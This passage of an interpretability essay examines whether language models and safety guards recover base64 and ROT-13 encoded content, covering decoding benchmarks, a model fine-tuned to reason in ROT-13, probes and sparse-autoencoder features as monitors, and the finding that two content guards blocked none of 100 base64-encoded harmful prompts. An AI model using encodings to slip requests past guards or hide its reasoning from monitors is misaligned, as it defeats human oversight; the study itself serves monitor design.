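However, a persistent feature from an order-aware SAE is weaker evidence that the model tracks the format, because the loss directly rewards persistence. Training the same kind of SAE on an untrained model would be a useful control, because it might find a persistent "code" feature there too.

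## What format features show about encoded inputs

The string "V2hhdCBpcyAyICsgMz8=" is base64 for "What is 2 + 3?". A language model that receives it can do up to three things: recognise the format, recover the content (meaning that its activations or output depend on the question itself), and respond as it would to the plain-text question, by answering 5.

The example comes from Florian Hartmann's *LLMs Understand Base64* (2024), a blog post about some early, informal trials. Chat models were surprisingly good at answering base64-encoded questions, but sometimes they replied in base64, decoded the question without answering it, or refused. A model that only decodes the question has recovered the content but hasn't responded as it would to a plain-text question. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a model could refuse without decoding any of the message.

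| What the model does | Evidence needed | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the format | A response to base64 whatever the message, and not to other text | A response to a few common fragments |
| Recovers the content | Different responses to different messages in the same encoding, matching their meaning | Memorised strings, or differences in length |
| Treats the content as in plain text | The same response to a message in both forms, once recovery is established | A reaction to the format alone |

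A format feature is evidence only for the first row, and this includes A/1/1544, the feature for base64 that encodes ASCII text. If the feature relies on the three bits that ASCII fixes at zero in each group, those bits are the same in every ASCII message. If it relies on familiar fragments instead, it may carry a little information about content, since "ICAg" encodes three spaces. Bricken and colleagues didn't test whether it responds differently to an encoded recipe and an encoded contract.

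### How well models recover base64

The simplest test of recovery is to ask a model to decode a string. *Base64Bench* (2025), a small benchmark published as a blog post, has 1,700 randomly generated strings, 50 for each of 34 types. The types range from common words and error messages to long runs of random characters. The benchmark tests both encoding and decoding of each string. The models had no tools and wrote only the answer, without reasoning first, except that GPT-5's reasoning could not be set lower than "minimal".

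Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave exactly the right answer on 75.9% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 on 73.7% and GPT-5 on 65.8%. When answers at least 95% similar to the correct string also counted, the two Claude models rose to 91.6% and 89.7%. These figures combine encoding and decoding, and most models were better at decoding.

Newer models have replaced all three. The results may also understate what was possible in late 2025, because the benchmark left out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which refused the task or set off output filters too often.

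Scores were lower on long random strings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded 42% of strings of about 130 random characters without error and decoded 58% without error. If each figure comes from 50 strings of one type, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the gap between encoding and decoding could be due to chance.

### A general method or memorised fragments?

Hartmann argues that models probably learn the rule for base64 because one rule takes less space than a list of all the encoded strings on the internet. That is plausible, but a model could also memorise the common cases without learning the rule. The smallest models in *Base64Bench* seem to have done this, since they could handle some common words but not random strings.

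The larger models' success on random strings is much better evidence of a general method. There are 62¹³⁰ possible strings of 130 letters and digits, so a model can't have seen a useful share of them in training. It could still have memorised smaller pieces, because Base64 converts each group of three characters separately, and letters and digits form only 238,328 such groups. A model that had memorised the encoding of every group could encode any string of letters and digits without doing arithmetic on bits.

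Such a model would still need to track where each group starts, because token boundaries don't follow the groups. So the results are evidence of a method that works on new strings, but they don't show whether it is closer to arithmetic or to a large lookup table. Measuring accuracy on groups that are very rare in ordinary text would help distinguish the two, since a lookup table should fail there first.

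Models may fail on longer strings because small errors accumulate, even if the method still works. A string of 130 characters has 44 groups. If errors in different groups are independent, a 42% chance of encoding the whole string correctly implies about 98% accuracy on each group. At that rate, a model would encode an 800-character string perfectly about once in 200 tries, and a 1,700-character string about once in 100,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded one string of about 800 characters, and no model encoded any string of 1,700 or more characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decoded one string of about 1,700 characters, which would be unlikely if errors were independent, so its errors may cluster in certain strings.

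A model that can decode a message on request may not do so when the message just appears in its input. Even when asked, it may never represent the whole decoded message in its activations at once, because it can decode the next few groups of characters at each step as it writes the output. A researcher who looked only at the activations on the encoded prompt might therefore find little of the content, even if the model can decode it perfectly.

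### Reading English from a model that writes ROT-13

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, looked for content inside a model that uses a much simpler code. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". They collected a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to ordinary prompts, converted the reasoning in those responses to ROT-13, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of the results. The model learned to reason in ROT-13 and give its final answer in English.

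The test set had 50 questions that each needed two intermediate facts. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors.

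Fang and Marks applied the logit lens to each layer's activations at each step of the encoded reasoning. In the middle-to-late layers, the top token was often the English translation of the word the model was writing in ROT-13. The match was best around layer 58 of 80.

They then tried to reconstruct whole passages without using the cipher. They took the top token at each step in layer 58, kept only those with high enough scores, and removed repeated words. For a question about the US president in 1905, the result included "find out where Roosevelt was born". A smaller language model turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one rated how closely the paragraphs matched the true reasoning. Filtering by score helped considerably, but averaging over neighbouring layers made little difference.

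A second method detected the meaning of the encoded text at much earlier layers. Fang and Marks recorded the model's activations at the end of a short text such as "Sally Ride", subtracted its activations on random words, and used the result as a probe. The probe matched the model's activations most closely where the encoded reasoning mentioned Sally Ride. The difference between the probe and a random control was largest around layer 20. Perhaps the model represents the person first, then chooses an English word for her, and converts the word into ROT-13 near the final layer.

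These measurements depend on what the text is about, while a base64 feature doesn't, so they are evidence about content. But the model wrote the ROT-13 text itself. It could have planned each word in English and encoded it just before output, and the logit lens would then show the English word even if the model couldn't read ROT-13. A test of whether the model can recover the English from encoded text would use text it hadn't written and look for the English words with the logit lens.

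ROT-13 is also an easy case, because unlike base64 it keeps word boundaries and always encodes a given letter the same way. Fang and Marks add that their light fine-tuning may have left most of the original model's English representations intact, and that a code that emerged through reinforcement learning might correspond less closely to English. They also left the unembedding matrix unchanged, which probably helped the logit lens.

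The experiment used no sparse autoencoder, so we don't know which dictionary features were active. A researcher could test a feature for some topic by measuring its activation on base64-encoded passages about that topic and on base64-encoded passages of the same length about something else. If the feature were active only on the first set, it would be responding to the content despite the encoding.

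### Whether safety monitors respond to encoded content

Safety training has not always carried over from plain text to encoded text. When a safety system lets a harmful encoded message through, it may have failed to recover the content, or recovered it and still not acted on it.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in two content guards, models that label prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings, including base64. For each guard, they trained a linear probe on the guard's activations to distinguish harmful from harmless plain-text prompts. They then applied the probe to the encoded prompts without retraining it and compared its result with the guard's own verdict.

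At first, the probe seemed to find harmful content almost everywhere. By an ordinary significance test, it worked on 17 of the 19 encodings for one guard and 12 for the other. After further controls, only three and four remained. The controls covered three problems:

- **Length:** The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones about 74. In base64, those become roughly 116 and 100 characters, so a probe could do better than chance without recovering a word.
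- **Surface patterns:** The team required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings that the guard's base model couldn't decode at all.
- **Familiar prompts:** The probe had been trained on the plain versions of the same prompts, so it might recognise a prompt rather than detect harm. Testing on unseen prompts lowered its best score from 0.985 to 0.845.

The score here is the AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

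Neither guard blocked any of the 100 harmful prompts encoded in base64. The probe's results on base64 didn't pass the controls, so Zhang and colleagues call the guards' recovery of base64 "unmeasured". The guards may still have recovered some content, since a linear probe at one position could miss content that the model spreads across several tokens or represents in another way.

The guards blocked no base64 prompts, even though each encoded prompt came with a sentence naming its encoding, so they don't treat the format itself as a sign of harm. The team also found little evidence that any guard blocked text in the other encodings just because it looked encoded.

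The clearest examples of a guard not acting on harmful content that a probe detected came from text with invisible characters between the letters. The two guards blocked 83 and 71 out of 100 harmful prompts in this form, and returned "safe" for another 8 and 7 in which the probe detected harmful content. We can't tell whether the guards could have used the information the probe found to reach their verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest ablating the probe's direction to see whether the verdict changes.

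*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe for harmful conversations on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on five character-level ciphers, none of them base64. The original model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC on them was about 0.60. After the model was fine-tuned to read them, the same probe reached as much as 0.9885 without retraining, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

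This is strong evidence that the probe depends on recovery. Once the model could read a cipher, its activations on harmful encoded text resembled those on harmful plain text closely enough for the old probe to work. The score of 0.60 may not mean that the original model recovered anything, because a difference in length could produce a score that high. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654 in the guard study.

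Detectors can also work on ciphers that were not in their training data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained on several fine-tuned models were over 99% accurate, including on unfamiliar families of ciphers.

All three studies used probes, and sparse autoencoder features could behave differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 9B feature for the phrase "living room". Its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for identifying sentences containing the phrase was 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 other languages, the feature was always less active than on the English, and it was inactive on the French. A feature for harmful English text could likewise stay inactive on an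 encoded version, even if the model could decode it.

### A format feature as a warning sign

A base64 feature doesn't depend on the encoded message, so it can't distinguish a harmful message from an image or a security certificate. It might still be a useful warning if encoded messages were harmful much more often than other messages. Its usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of encoded messages that are harmful.

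Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million messages, of which 2,000 contain base64 and ten of those are harmful. The base64 feature activates on 90% of the messages that contain base64 and on 0.1% of the rest. It flags 1,800 messages with base64, including nine harmful ones, and 998 without it. Only about one alert in 311 is for a harmful encoded message.

Improving the base64 feature wouldn't help much. Even a perfect base64 detector would flag 2,000 messages, of which ten, or one in 200, would be harmful. A feature for encoded text, such as A/1/1544, could do better by ignoring images and keys. If 400 of those messages contained encoded text, including all ten harmful ones, a perfect version of that feature would flag only those 400, and one in 40 would be harmful.

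A program can detect base64 without a language model by searching for long runs of characters from the base64 alphabet and trying to decode them at each of the four possible starting positions. The search alone would also match hexadecimal and file paths, but decoding rules out most of these false matches. Ten consecutive random groups of four characters would all decode to printable ASCII only about once in eight trillion tries.

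An ordinary classifier can judge the content of decoded text. Suppose the program finds all 2,000 base64 messages, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Alerts | Harmful messages among them | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 feature | 2,798 | 9 | 1 in 311 |
| Perfect base64 detector | 2,000 | 10 | 1 in 200 |
| Decode, then classify | 49 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

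The 2% error rate may be too low, especially for harmless messages about sensitive subjects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. If the classifier flagged 30% of the harmless messages in the example, there would be 606 alerts, and one in 67 would be for a harmful message, which is still better than using the format alone.

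A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on how it combines scores across tokens. Suppose a base64 feature is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, and a monitor flags any conversation in which it is active. A 3,000-token conversation would then have about a 26% chance of a false alarm, if the errors were independent. Harm probes have a similar problem, because a few alarming words can outweigh the rest of a harmless conversation. He et al. average each probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens and then average the eight highest windows. Combined with a penalty for uneven scores on harmless conversations, this raised the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier methods. The same approach should suit a format feature, since real base64 usually activates it on many tokens in a row.

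A learned format feature may cope better than a fixed pattern with text that doesn't follow the format's rules exactly. For example, the DNA feature in the one-layer model handled spaces and punctuation that its proxy rejected. Checking a feature also takes little extra compute if the model is already running. In a ReLU dictionary, it takes one dot product per token. A TopK dictionary requires more computation because the feature has to be compared with all the others.

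A format feature could also help researchers interpret a harm probe's score. He and colleagues tested a probe that was almost useless on ciphers the model couldn't read, so a low score on encoded text may mean only that the model didn't recover the content. If a format feature is active and the harm probe isn't, the system could decode the text and check it again, or send it to a person if decoding fails.

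### Features compared with simple probes

A linear probe trained on examples of base64 and other text could detect base64 from a model's activations without a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes with dictionaries on 113 yes-or-no detection tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included identifying front-page headlines and checking whether one sentence follows logically from another.

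The sparse autoencoder method used a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard classifiers that used the model's activations directly. The researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, measured it on separate test data, and checked whether results improved when the sparse autoencoder method was one of the options.

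With plenty of balanced data, the selection process chose the sparse autoencoder method for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. There was also no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes, although features might be expected to help more when data are poor because they already correspond to recognisable properties. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the sparse autoencoder method when some training labels were changed at random, or when the test text was of a different kind from the training data.

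Anthropic's earlier *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (2024) found that features had a slight advantage in classifying prompts about biological weapons as harmful or harmless. The experiment used activations from the model's middle layer, and some of the dictionaries had extra biology text in their training data. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

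Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak comparison may explain the difference. Anthropic took the highest value that each feature and each number in the raw activations reached anywhere in the prompt. That works well for features, which often represent something on their own, but poorly for raw activations, whose individual numbers usually don't. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest activation on 60 tasks, features won 19.6% of the time against probes that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% after they added a probe that learned which tokens to attend to.

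Features made it easier to see what a classifier was using. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. The classifier could therefore score well by using a difference in format that had nothing to do with who wrote the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found the problem through the feature, but they could also have found it by running an ordinary probe on other text and looking at the tokens that activated it most.

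The case for an ordinary probe is especially strong for base64, because a program can generate as many labelled examples as needed. These can include cases that features tend to miss, such as lone digits, and cases likely to cause false alarms, such as hexadecimal. A dictionary is more useful for finding formats that nobody has thought to label. Researchers can then collect examples of those formats and train probes on them.
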